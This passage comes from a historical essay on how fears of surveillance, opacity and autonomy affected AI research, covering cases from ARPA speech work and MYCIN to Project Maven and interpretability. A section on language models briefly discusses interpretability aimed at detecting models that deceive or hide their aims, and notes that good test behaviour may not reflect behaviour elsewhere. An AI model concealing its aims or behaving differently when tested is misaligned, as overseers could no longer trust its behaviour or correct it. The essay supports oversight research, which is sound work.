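McCarthy (1976) responded two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He thought the country had suffered because scientists had become estranged from defence. He worried that Weizenbaum's book would help people who wanted the power to approve or forbid research, and he asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not doing something Weizenbaum would call obscene. The objection is fair, because the book offered no workable rule for deciding this in advance. McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate, and one of his proposed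 questions was whether ARPA's speech research was immoral.

### How ARPA's speech program ended

ARPA dropped its speech program that same year, but the timing alone doesn't show that Weizenbaum was the reason. The program had begun in 1971 against the advice of a committee under John Pierce, who had also chaired the inquiry into machine translation. Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, recalled Pierce saying that a computer could never understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that knew 10,000 words and could follow any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to continue for another five.

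Several groups demonstrated systems at the end of the five years, though the one that the Stanford Research Institute built with the System Development Corporation was never tested. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the targets, and the National Research Council says it may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled at the start exactly how to test the systems. If a system knows 1,000 words but its grammar allows only 30 of them at any point in a sentence, recognizing each word is far easier. Managers could reasonably disagree about whether such a system had passed. Some researchers and ARPA managers decided that the research program had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

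Judging by the dates alone, fear could have contributed. The book came out early in 1976, a few months after the news about the NSA, and McCarthy's challenge shows that people in the field were arguing about the morality of the program just as it was ending. Some members of Congress had also questioned speech research, though the council connects their doubts with the Mansfield Amendment and its requirement of military relevance.

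The rest of the evidence points to technical and managerial causes. J. C. R. Licklider, who had founded ARPA's computing office and sat on the program's advisory board, later said that the program had met its main objectives but had failed to produce "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Other observers blamed ARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature field. Surveillance does not appear in any of the explanations that the council collected, though most came from insiders, who might not have brought it up. But ARPA also cut funding for robotics in those years, and robotics had not raised fears of wiretapping.

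IBM carried on, which is hard to explain if fear had made the subject untouchable. In 1975 it hired James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon as graduate students. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers rules of grammar and knowledge of what a speaker was likely to mean. The Bakers relied on statistics. For each possible string of words, a statistical recogniser multiplies two probabilities:

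score = P(these sounds, if the speaker said these words) × P(the speaker would say these words)

The program then picks the string with the highest score. Suppose the sound after "post the" fits "mail" and "male" equally well. If "mail" follows those two words once in 50 times and "male" once in 5,000, "mail" scores 100 times higher, so the program can choose it without using the word's meaning.

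The Bakers' program at IBM had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode one sentence on a large computer, so a sponsor who wanted a system to demonstrate to generals in 1976 had good reason to be disappointed. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was too slow to sell simpler systems, and they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a program for personal computers that could take continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

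The agency, by then renamed DARPA, returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. In 1978 Congress had begun requiring court orders for many intelligence wiretaps inside the United States, which might have reassured some critics. DARPA's own change was to the program's tests, and it corrected the fault that had ended the first program. Managers and researchers now agreed in advance how to measure success, and the agency held annual evaluations that drew in companies and universities from several countries.

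Those evaluations later sped up the technology that Weizenbaum had feared. In a 2009 assessment quoted by The Intercept (2015), the British eavesdropping agency GCHQ called DARPA's evaluations "the main driving force" behind improvements in turning speech into text and said that the NSA had done much to steer them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA was using speech recognition widely. Common Dreams (2015) quotes The Intercept's explanation that spies could once monitor only a tiny share of international calls because a person had to listen to them, a point Weizenbaum had made in 1976.

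Joseph Weizenbaum was right that speech recognition would be used for surveillance, but there is no sign that he slowed the research. He also underrated its other uses. By 1990 disabled people were using one of Dragon's early dictation programs, although they had to pause between words, and a ban on speech research in 1976 would have deprived them of it. *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, in The New Republic, concludes that he arguably failed to reawaken his colleagues' consciences.

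### Refusing military money in the 1980s

Benjamin Kuipers was one of the young researchers who disliked Weizenbaum's book, but he later made the kind of choice it recommended. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, a note he sent to McCarthy from MIT's AI laboratory, Kuipers (1976) complained of the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations", though he agreed that a human must answer for anything a machine does. Kuipers was a Quaker and had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War. In 1977 he finished a thesis on cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way around.

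In the essay *Why don't I take military funding?*, Kuipers explains that the only agency interested in funding more of his research on cognitive maps wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way to a target. He switched to AI in medicine, which led him to study how to reason about physical systems, such as the human body, from incomplete information. Once he was better established, he returned to cognitive maps with civilian funding. The switch delayed his own contribution to machine navigation, but other people worked on navigation in the meantime.

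Fear alone does not explain why Terry Winograd turned away from AI. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a celebrated program that discussed and moved coloured blocks in a simulated world. In the 1980s he moved to designing software that suits the people who use it. His main reason was intellectual. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, argues that programs like SHRDLU could never understand language as people do, because human understanding depends on a shared background that nobody can write down as rules. Winograd was also worried about misuse, and he warned universities about the conditions attached to military funding.

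He also helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which grew out of discussions among computer scientists in Palo Alto in 1981 about the risk of accidental nuclear war. The group criticised Strategic Computing's plan to hand critical military decisions to machines that would behave unpredictably in unforeseen situations. Its members gave the public a well-informed account of the risks, but federal spending on AI kept rising.

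Geoffrey Hinton's refusal had the largest consequences of any in this period, but it attracted little notice. He was a neural network researcher at Carnegie Mellon until 1987, when he moved to the University of Toronto. *The New York Times* reported much later that he had been reluctant to take Pentagon money, which paid for most AI research at Carnegie Mellon. He had other reasons too, including an offer from a Canadian research institute that freed him from most teaching. In 2012 he and two of his students in Toronto built the image recognition program that led most of the field to adopt deep learning. Nobody can say whether he would have done the same in Pittsburgh, but his objection to military money helped move the work to another country and does not seem to have held it back.

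### Joseph Redmon and computer vision

Redmon was the main author of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in pictures. Many earlier programs examined thousands of patches of each picture separately. YOLO divides the picture into a grid and, in a single pass through a neural network, predicts where the objects are and what they are. This made it fast enough for live video, and so useful for robots and cars as well as surveillance cameras and drones. The US Navy's research office had paid for part of the work.

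In February 2020, during an argument on Twitter about whether researchers should have to discuss the social effects of their papers, Redmon wrote that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He said he had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy, who had been maintaining his own version of Redmon's code, published YOLOv4 with two colleagues in Taiwan. They reported that it was about 10% more accurate than Redmon's last version and 12% faster. A company released a program called YOLOv5 that June. Redmon had made his code public, so anyone could continue from where he had stopped. His motive for stopping is very clear, but the research continued without a noticeable pause.

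### Google and Project Maven

Two years before Redmon's announcement, Google employees had objected to a military use of the same kind of technology. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use computers to identify people, vehicles and buildings in the huge quantity of video that drones were recording, and Google took a contract to help. When employees learned about it early in 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". The number of signatures later rose to about 4,000, and *Gizmodo* reported that about a dozen employees had resigned.

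In response to the protest, Google told its staff in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance systems that break internationally accepted norms. Google would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That October it decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

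Technical causes don't explain these decisions well. Google was able to do the work, the Pentagon wanted more of it, and the decision came within weeks of the letter. Managers may not have shared their employees' fear, but they only needed to worry about losing engineers whom competitors wanted to hire.

Other companies took over Google's part of the project. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had always been willing to work for the armed forces, became the project's best-known contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft took on some of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven's main software, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's share had been tiny by comparison, so the protest cannot have held the project back for long, though it may have delayed it by some months while the Pentagon found replacements.

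Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika explained that countries were now competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. Fear of rivals, which had also helped win support for Strategic Computing in 1983, was replacing fear of misuse. That July the Pentagon awarded Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

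Employees had less power by then. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. The pledge had kept Google out of weapons work for nearly seven years. No other refusal described here held back an organisation for as long, but the work moved to companies whose staff had fewer objections.

### Hinton, Bengio and Coxon

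Since 2023 the best-known refusals have been motivated by fear of AI autonomy. Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He thought machines might become more intelligent than people much sooner than he had expected. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so his departure probably hurt Google's prestige more than its research.

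Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, shifted his own research to AI safety after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict things without having goals of its own. His shift redirected more research than Kuipers's because students and donors follow a scientist of his standing, but the companies building agents continued to do so.

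In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports (2026) reported in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

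On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio also urged safety-minded employees to leave the companies building the most advanced systems. Two months is too short to judge how that appeal, or Coxon's resignation, has affected the research.

### Replacement and influence

The oldest objection to these researchers is that somebody else would have done the work. Weizenbaum heard it often, and in an interview with MIT's student newspaper, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he answered that the same reasoning would excuse murder, since people will be murdered anyway. This is a convincing reply to the excuse, but it does not show that refusing reduces the amount of work done. In the same interview he said that if concern had been widespread and deep among computer scientists, progress "might be somewhat slower than it is", and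 he took the speed of progress as a sign that most of them were not worried. That inference is weak, because a well-funded field can move fast even when many people in it have doubts.

The effect of a refusal depends on how hard the person is to replace. Suppose an engineer refuses to spend five years on a weapons project, and the company takes three months to find an equally good replacement. The project loses three months of one person's work. If the engineer spends the five years on medical software instead, and would not otherwise have done so, medicine gains far more than the weapons project loses. The cases of Wiener and Kuipers fit this pattern fairly well. It also suggests why refusals look ineffective to anyone who looks only at the refused work.

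Replacing researchers who refuse takes longer when few others have their skills, or when most people with those skills refuse at the same time. The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 worked because nearly everyone able to do the experiments joined in. In AI, Google's employees came closest to this, but only within one company. Redmon was at the opposite extreme because he had already released his code, which others could use to continue his work.

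A second objection is that people who leave an organisation lose their say in what it does. Wiener's 1948 warning applies to Bengio's appeal, because if the people most worried about safety leave, those who remain may be less careful. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has stayed, although the Center for AI Safety reports that he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He thinks the company's current models are low-risk. His staying may be worth more than a well-publicised resignation if he can get a dangerous model delayed or changed. Otherwise, it may mainly help the company recruit other people who share his worries.

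Staying does not guarantee influence either. Weizenbaum had tenure and was famous, and he remained at MIT until he retired in 1988, but his colleagues carried on with their military research. Hinton and Coxon, by contrast, reached a far larger audience by resigning than they could have from inside. Politicians may act on what they hear, but any effect on research would then come through laws and budgets and take longer to appear.

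Most of the Google employees who protested the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 stayed in their jobs. They succeeded by signing a protest letter while they still worked there, and the few resignations made it believable that more would follow. The threat to leave gave them influence that quiet staff and former employees would not have had, and that influence lasted as long as Google feared losing them.

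## The design of systems: how worry about opacity created lines of research

A researcher who is worried about a technology can also stay and change its design. Fear of opacity is the easiest of the three fears to address this way, because a programmer can make a system display its reasons or choose a method whose reasoning people can follow. Both take effort that could have gone into making the system more accurate, so these designs are good evidence that research changed direction. They are weaker evidence that fear caused the change, since programmers want to see what their programs are doing even when nobody is afraid.

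### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

In the 1970s, a Stanford team built MYCIN, an expert system to advise doctors on infections. It worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. It eventually contained about 450 rules and 1,000 other facts. One rule was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8 out of 1, that it is *Neisseria*.

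The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules whose conclusions identified one, then for rules that could establish whether those rules' conditions were met. It prompted the doctor for any information it could not infer, and a doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question could type WHY.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Under this rule, a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism able to live with or without oxygen probably belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had caught it outside hospital. MYCIN already had evidence that the organism had those three traits. A second WHY brought up the next rule, which used the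 family to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to trace a conclusion back to its evidence. When he did this for the conclusion that the organism was gram-negative, the program cited his own answer to question 11.

These explanations were accurate because MYCIN recorded the rules it used and displayed them. But it could not explain why a rule was true. This became obvious when William Clancey, a member of the team, tried to use the rules for teaching. A rule might link a symptom directly to a disease and omit the biology in between, which an experienced doctor could fill in but a student could not. Readable rules did not give the program common sense either. John McCarthy once told it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and it accepted the answer.

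Randall Davis, another member of the team, wrote a companion program called TEIRESIAS, which used the explanations to help doctors correct the rules. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) demonstrated it by deleting one of MYCIN's rules and letting a medical expert look for the fault. The expert disagreed with MYCIN's suggestion of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS showed him the rule behind the suggestion, which applied only if the organism's family was unknown. He replied that MYCIN should have been able to deduce the family. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that might have done so, showed which condition had failed in each, and prompted him for a new rule. He typed one in English and corrected the parts the program misinterpreted, without writing any code.

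### Debugging or distrust?

TEIRESIAS suggests a technical reason for building explanation tools: people needed them to find mistakes and enter knowledge. The origin of MYCIN's commands supports this. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the program, first added a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in LISP code. At the team's weekly meetings, people realised that translating the rule into English would partly justify to a doctor the questions MYCIN asked. Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

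The team told this story in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of its 1984 book on the project, and admitted that explanation had not been a primary focus at first. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's last chapter, gives a slightly different account, in which the team tried from the start to let doctors see the program's reasoning because it assumed they would not take advice from a program they could not examine. The earlier chapter is more convincing because it is more detailed and makes the team look less far-sighted.

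The worry about doctors became important in 1973, when Anthony Gorry of MIT published an article about his group's program for acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought it also needed to explain them in terms a physician could understand. The Stanford team agreed at once, and explanation became a major part of its research for the next two years. Later the team adapted the code that calculated doses so that MYCIN could explain those too.

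The need to enter knowledge might explain the effort that went into English explanations, because the doctors who supplied the rules could not read LISP. Debugging alone doesn't explain it, since programmers could look for errors by reading LISP. Gorry had both purposes in mind, as he wanted experts to understand the program's steps so that they could correct them. Clancey later argued similarly in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that spelling out the knowledge behind the rules would make a system easier to understand and modify.

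Some version of the WHY command would therefore probably have existed even if nobody had worried about doctors' trust. That worry best explains why the team turned a debugging command into a research subject. Like IBM's sales executives, the researchers were worried about other people's reactions, since they understood MYCIN well themselves but expected that doctors would not.

Clancey had a different motive. He later wrote that he had wanted to understand the medicine and logic behind the rules, and that the AI research goals of the time "framed" this as research on explanation and teaching. Curiosity probably motivated some of the work presented under those goals.

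### What doctors wanted

Hospitals did not adopt MYCIN, even though it could explain its advice. The advice was good enough. In one test, outside specialists disagreed with it no more often than with Stanford's own experts. But a doctor who wanted it had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour.

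*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* lists other reasons why the team stopped developing MYCIN in 1978. Most doctors were satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for expanding the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in fixing the design than in testing it on a ward. Their next system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow plans for cancer treatment. It took five to seven minutes at a terminal and replaced a form that they would otherwise have filled in by hand. A Stanford clinic began using it in May 1981.

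By then the team had finally asked doctors what they wanted. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a two-day Stanford course on computers in medicine. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated doctors who had not, out of 149 who received the questionnaire. They rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 to +2, including these:

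| A computer consultant should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| Learn from medical experts | 0.84 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
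| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the doctors' demands, well ahead of perfect accuracy. The order was much the same whether or not the doctors had signed up for the course, which suggests that enthusiasts did not produce the result. But all the doctors lived near or worked with the university where Shortliffe had spent years promoting explanation. They also did not have to choose between a program that explained itself and one that saved more patients, so they could agree with a demand without giving anything up.

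The doctors did not seem very frightened. They thought it unlikely that such programs would reduce the need for specialists, and worried mainly about government control, cost and patients blaming the computer for mistakes. Their wish for explanations may have come mostly from professional responsibility, because a doctor is legally answerable for a prescription whoever suggested it. The survey did influence later research, since the Stanford team cited the result as its reason for continuing to study explanation, but it can't have prompted WHY and HOW, which were several years old by then.

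### The pneumonia model

In the 1990s a group centred on the University of Pittsburgh had to choose between a readable model and an opaque one that was more accurate. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others more cheaply at home. The main database covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. The group trained its models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the rest.

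Neural networks predicted risk best, but the group decided not to use them. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project as a student, explained the decision twenty years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper reports that another program in the project, which learned readable rules, had concluded that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in serious danger.

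The neural network had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers could have corrected that, for instance by removing asthma from the data and retraining the network, but they were more afraid of similar mistakes they didn't know about. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The group decided to use only readable models such as logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of a patient's characteristics. Logistic regression had learned the asthma mistake too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

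How much accuracy the group gave up depends on the data. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On one set of patients the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the main database the gap was only about 0.02. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality*, compared eight methods on that database by the share of patients who died after the model had predicted they would live. Over the range that interested them, all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

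The project's papers from the 1990s also give a practical reason for preferring simple models. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, wanted a model that a doctor could work out on paper. The neural network had about 600 weights and needed 46 facts about each patient, while logistic regression needed 20. But Cooper and colleagues also complained in 1997 that it was hard to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, so Caruana did not invent the worry about opacity afterwards.

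The asthma rule itself rests more on his memory, since the sample rules that Ambrosino and colleagues printed concern age, blood oxygen and blood pressure, not asthma. But they did point out the flaw behind it, which is that all their patients had been in hospital, so the data could not show what would happen to the same people at home.

The group later returned to neural networks. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, including Caruana, built 11 models from the records of 1,601 patients and tested them on 686 others. A special kind of neural network again did best. This time the researchers estimated what hospitals would gain by using it and argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

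He then spent years looking for a method that was both accurate and readable. Caruana and colleagues' 2015 model has this form:

g(expected outcome) = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g converts the probability of death to another scale, usually the logarithm of the odds. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one characteristic, such as age, changes the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The age curve rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those over 85. That difference of 0.6 in log-odds multiplies the odds of dying by e^0.6, or about 1.8, if nothing else changes.

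The new model scored 0.857 on the main database, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. It found the asthma pattern again, and a doctor could remove it by flattening one graph. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk, probably because those patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew because the rule-learning program had missed them.

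Whether such a pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. In his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under their usual treatment. It is dangerous only when used to decide on treatment.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders had to explain their decisions long before machine learning became common. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race and other characteristics and gave rejected applicants the right to know the specific reasons. A lender could not just tell applicants that their score was too low. Legislators feared that secrecy would hide discrimination, and hoped that applicants who knew the reasons could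 correct errors or improve their finances.

Lenders met the requirement with reason codes, short standard statements such as "too many recent late payments". These are easy to produce from a scorecard, which gives points for each fact about an applicant. A scorecard might give up to 100 points for a good payment history, 90 for low debt and 60 for a long credit history. An applicant who gets 40, 60 and 50 has lost 60 points on payments, 30 on debt and 10 on length of history, and the lender lists the largest losses first.

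An ordinary neural network makes this much harder, because the effect of one fact depends on all the others. For some applicants, an extra late payment might even raise the score. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network designed to meet the rule. Equifax constrained the network so that each factor could move the score in only one direction, which kept the reasons sensible. This is a fairly clear case of redirection, because the constraint would have been much less useful if lenders had not had to explain their decisions.

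The rule may also have slowed the use of neural networks in lending. Banks had been using them to detect card fraud since the early 1990s, when HNC introduced its Falcon system. A fraud alert does not require the same kind of letter. But flexible networks also have more of an advantage in fraud detection, because criminals keep changing their methods, while simple scorecards work well in lending. The comparison makes a slowdown plausible but does not show its size.

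European lawmakers acted on a similar fear. France gave people a right in 1978 to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated decisions about them, and the European Union adopted a related right in 1995. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this required an explanation of the individual decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems.

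The GDPR led to new research before it even took effect. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, then working in Oxford and London, proposed what they called counterfactual explanations and named the regulation in the title of their paper. Their method looks for the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision:

find x′ as close as possible to x, such that f(x′) = approval

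Here x is the applicant's data and f is the lender's model. The answer might be that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. The method lets the lender keep using an opaque model and give a useful reason without revealing how the model works. The rule, which people expected to hold back opaque systems, thus also led to a method for keeping them in use.

### DARPA's explainable AI program

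DARPA announced a program on explainable AI in 2016, four years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, and ran it from 2017 to 2021. By then opaque systems had become good enough that the armed forces wanted to use them. David Gunning, the program's first manager, worried that an intelligence analyst who could not tell why a system had flagged a truck would either ignore the system or trust it too much. The program fits the National Research Council's claim that controversy changed the objectives of AI research, though the controversy here was mostly about whether the systems were useful to their owners.

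The researchers tried three approaches. Some altered deep networks so that their internal parts corresponded to things a person could name. Others improved methods that people could already read. A third group left the network's internals unexamined, varied its inputs slightly and fitted a simpler model to its outputs. Unlike MYCIN's rules, the simpler model did not make the decision it explains, so its explanation can be convincing but wrong.

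DARPA's managers reviewed the results in 2021 and reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved people's performance only under some conditions. The task had to be hard enough for people to benefit from help, and an explanation that took too much effort to understand could make them perform worse. In a separate experiment the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The MYCIN team had listed acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of explanation, but an explanation that persuades people to accept wrong advice eases their fear of opacity without reducing the danger.

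### Looking inside language models

Research on opaque models can help explain a single decision, such as why a bank's model turned down an applicant. Since about 2020, fear of AI autonomy has given this research a new purpose, as some researchers try to find out whether a language model is pursuing aims that its answers don't reveal. This requires examining the network itself, an approach they call mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah developed much of it at Google and OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic in 2021.

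The main obstacle is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One solution is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the first network's activity into a much longer list of features. Researchers train it to make this total as small as possible:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

Here x is the original activity and x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how much the second counts relative to the first. Ideally, each feature then stands for one idea.

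In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. Changing the feature and observing the effect gave stronger evidence of what it did than a plausible explanation after the fact. In 2025 another Anthropic team traced the steps by which a model wrote a rhyming couplet and found that it picked the rhyme before it began the second line. The tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the team moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

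The motive for interpretability research is easier to document than the motive behind MYCIN. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that people needed to understand AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful, partly so that they could detect deception. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good aims, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which is a strong reason to study a model's internal workings. Some laboratories also avoid penalising what models write in their step-by-step reasoning,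 so that it stays readable.

Debugging is also a motive, as it was at Stanford, because a company that can find the cause of a model's mistakes can sell a better model. Some researchers are curious about how networks work. A few designers of new kinds of network have borrowed ideas from interpretability, which may have sped up AI slightly. But commercial debugging would not require a focus on hidden aims and deception. The fear of autonomy probably explains that focus and a good part of the funding, though safety research of all kinds still makes up a small share of AI papers.

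### Did worry about opacity slow anything down?

Neural networks were unpopular for long periods, but apparently not because they were opaque. In the 2000s many researchers preferred support vector machines and boosted trees, which Caruana and colleagues also class as relatively unintelligible. Expert systems were readable and declined anyway. Researchers seem to have chosen methods for their accuracy, cost and convenience, and when neural networks began to beat other methods on accuracy in the 2010s, most of the field moved to them within a few years.

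Deep learning had its first big successes in image recognition, speech recognition and translation, where users rarely ask for reasons. A person can look at a photograph and see whether the program has labelled it correctly. Any slowdown is more likely to have happened in medicine and lending, where it mainly affected the use of opaque systems. The pneumonia group, for example, kept its neural network away from patients but went on improving it. Even so, by 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans and many based on deep learning.

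In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton argued for accepting opacity by asking people to choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. Most people would choose the machine, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. But Hinton's example assumes that the 90% is known and will still hold when hospitals start using the machine. The pneumonia network also had the best score, but that score came from patients whom hospitals had already admitted and treated. If hospitals had used the network to send people with asthma home, that score would no longer have applied to them.

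## Counts of papers and datasets

A resignation or a redesigned medical program shows what a few people did about their fears. Finding out whether enough researchers acted the same way to change the whole field requires counting. Counts of papers and datasets measure how much work researchers publish and which subjects they are moving towards. They show little about motive, because a researcher who leaves face recognition is missing from the next year's total whether the reason was fear or boredom. Even when the total rises, it might have risen faster if nobody had been afraid.

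### Safety's share of AI research

AI safety is the field where fear is most likely to have added papers. The latest count is in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability (including explainability), and general capabilities.

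| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of papers on topics other than safety roughly quadrupled over the same period, from 2,692 to 10,980. Safety's share of the field has grown, which is consistent with some researchers moving into safety, but the field as a whole is growing quickly and shows no sign of slowing down.

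Fear probably explains only part of the increase. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available were. Worry about AI may have spread to ordinary university departments, or safety may have become an ordinary subject that doctoral students can choose because conferences accept papers on it. The timing fits both explanations, since the share rose fastest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which frightened many people but also gave researchers a new kind of system to study and companies a commercial reason to prevent unwanted behaviour.

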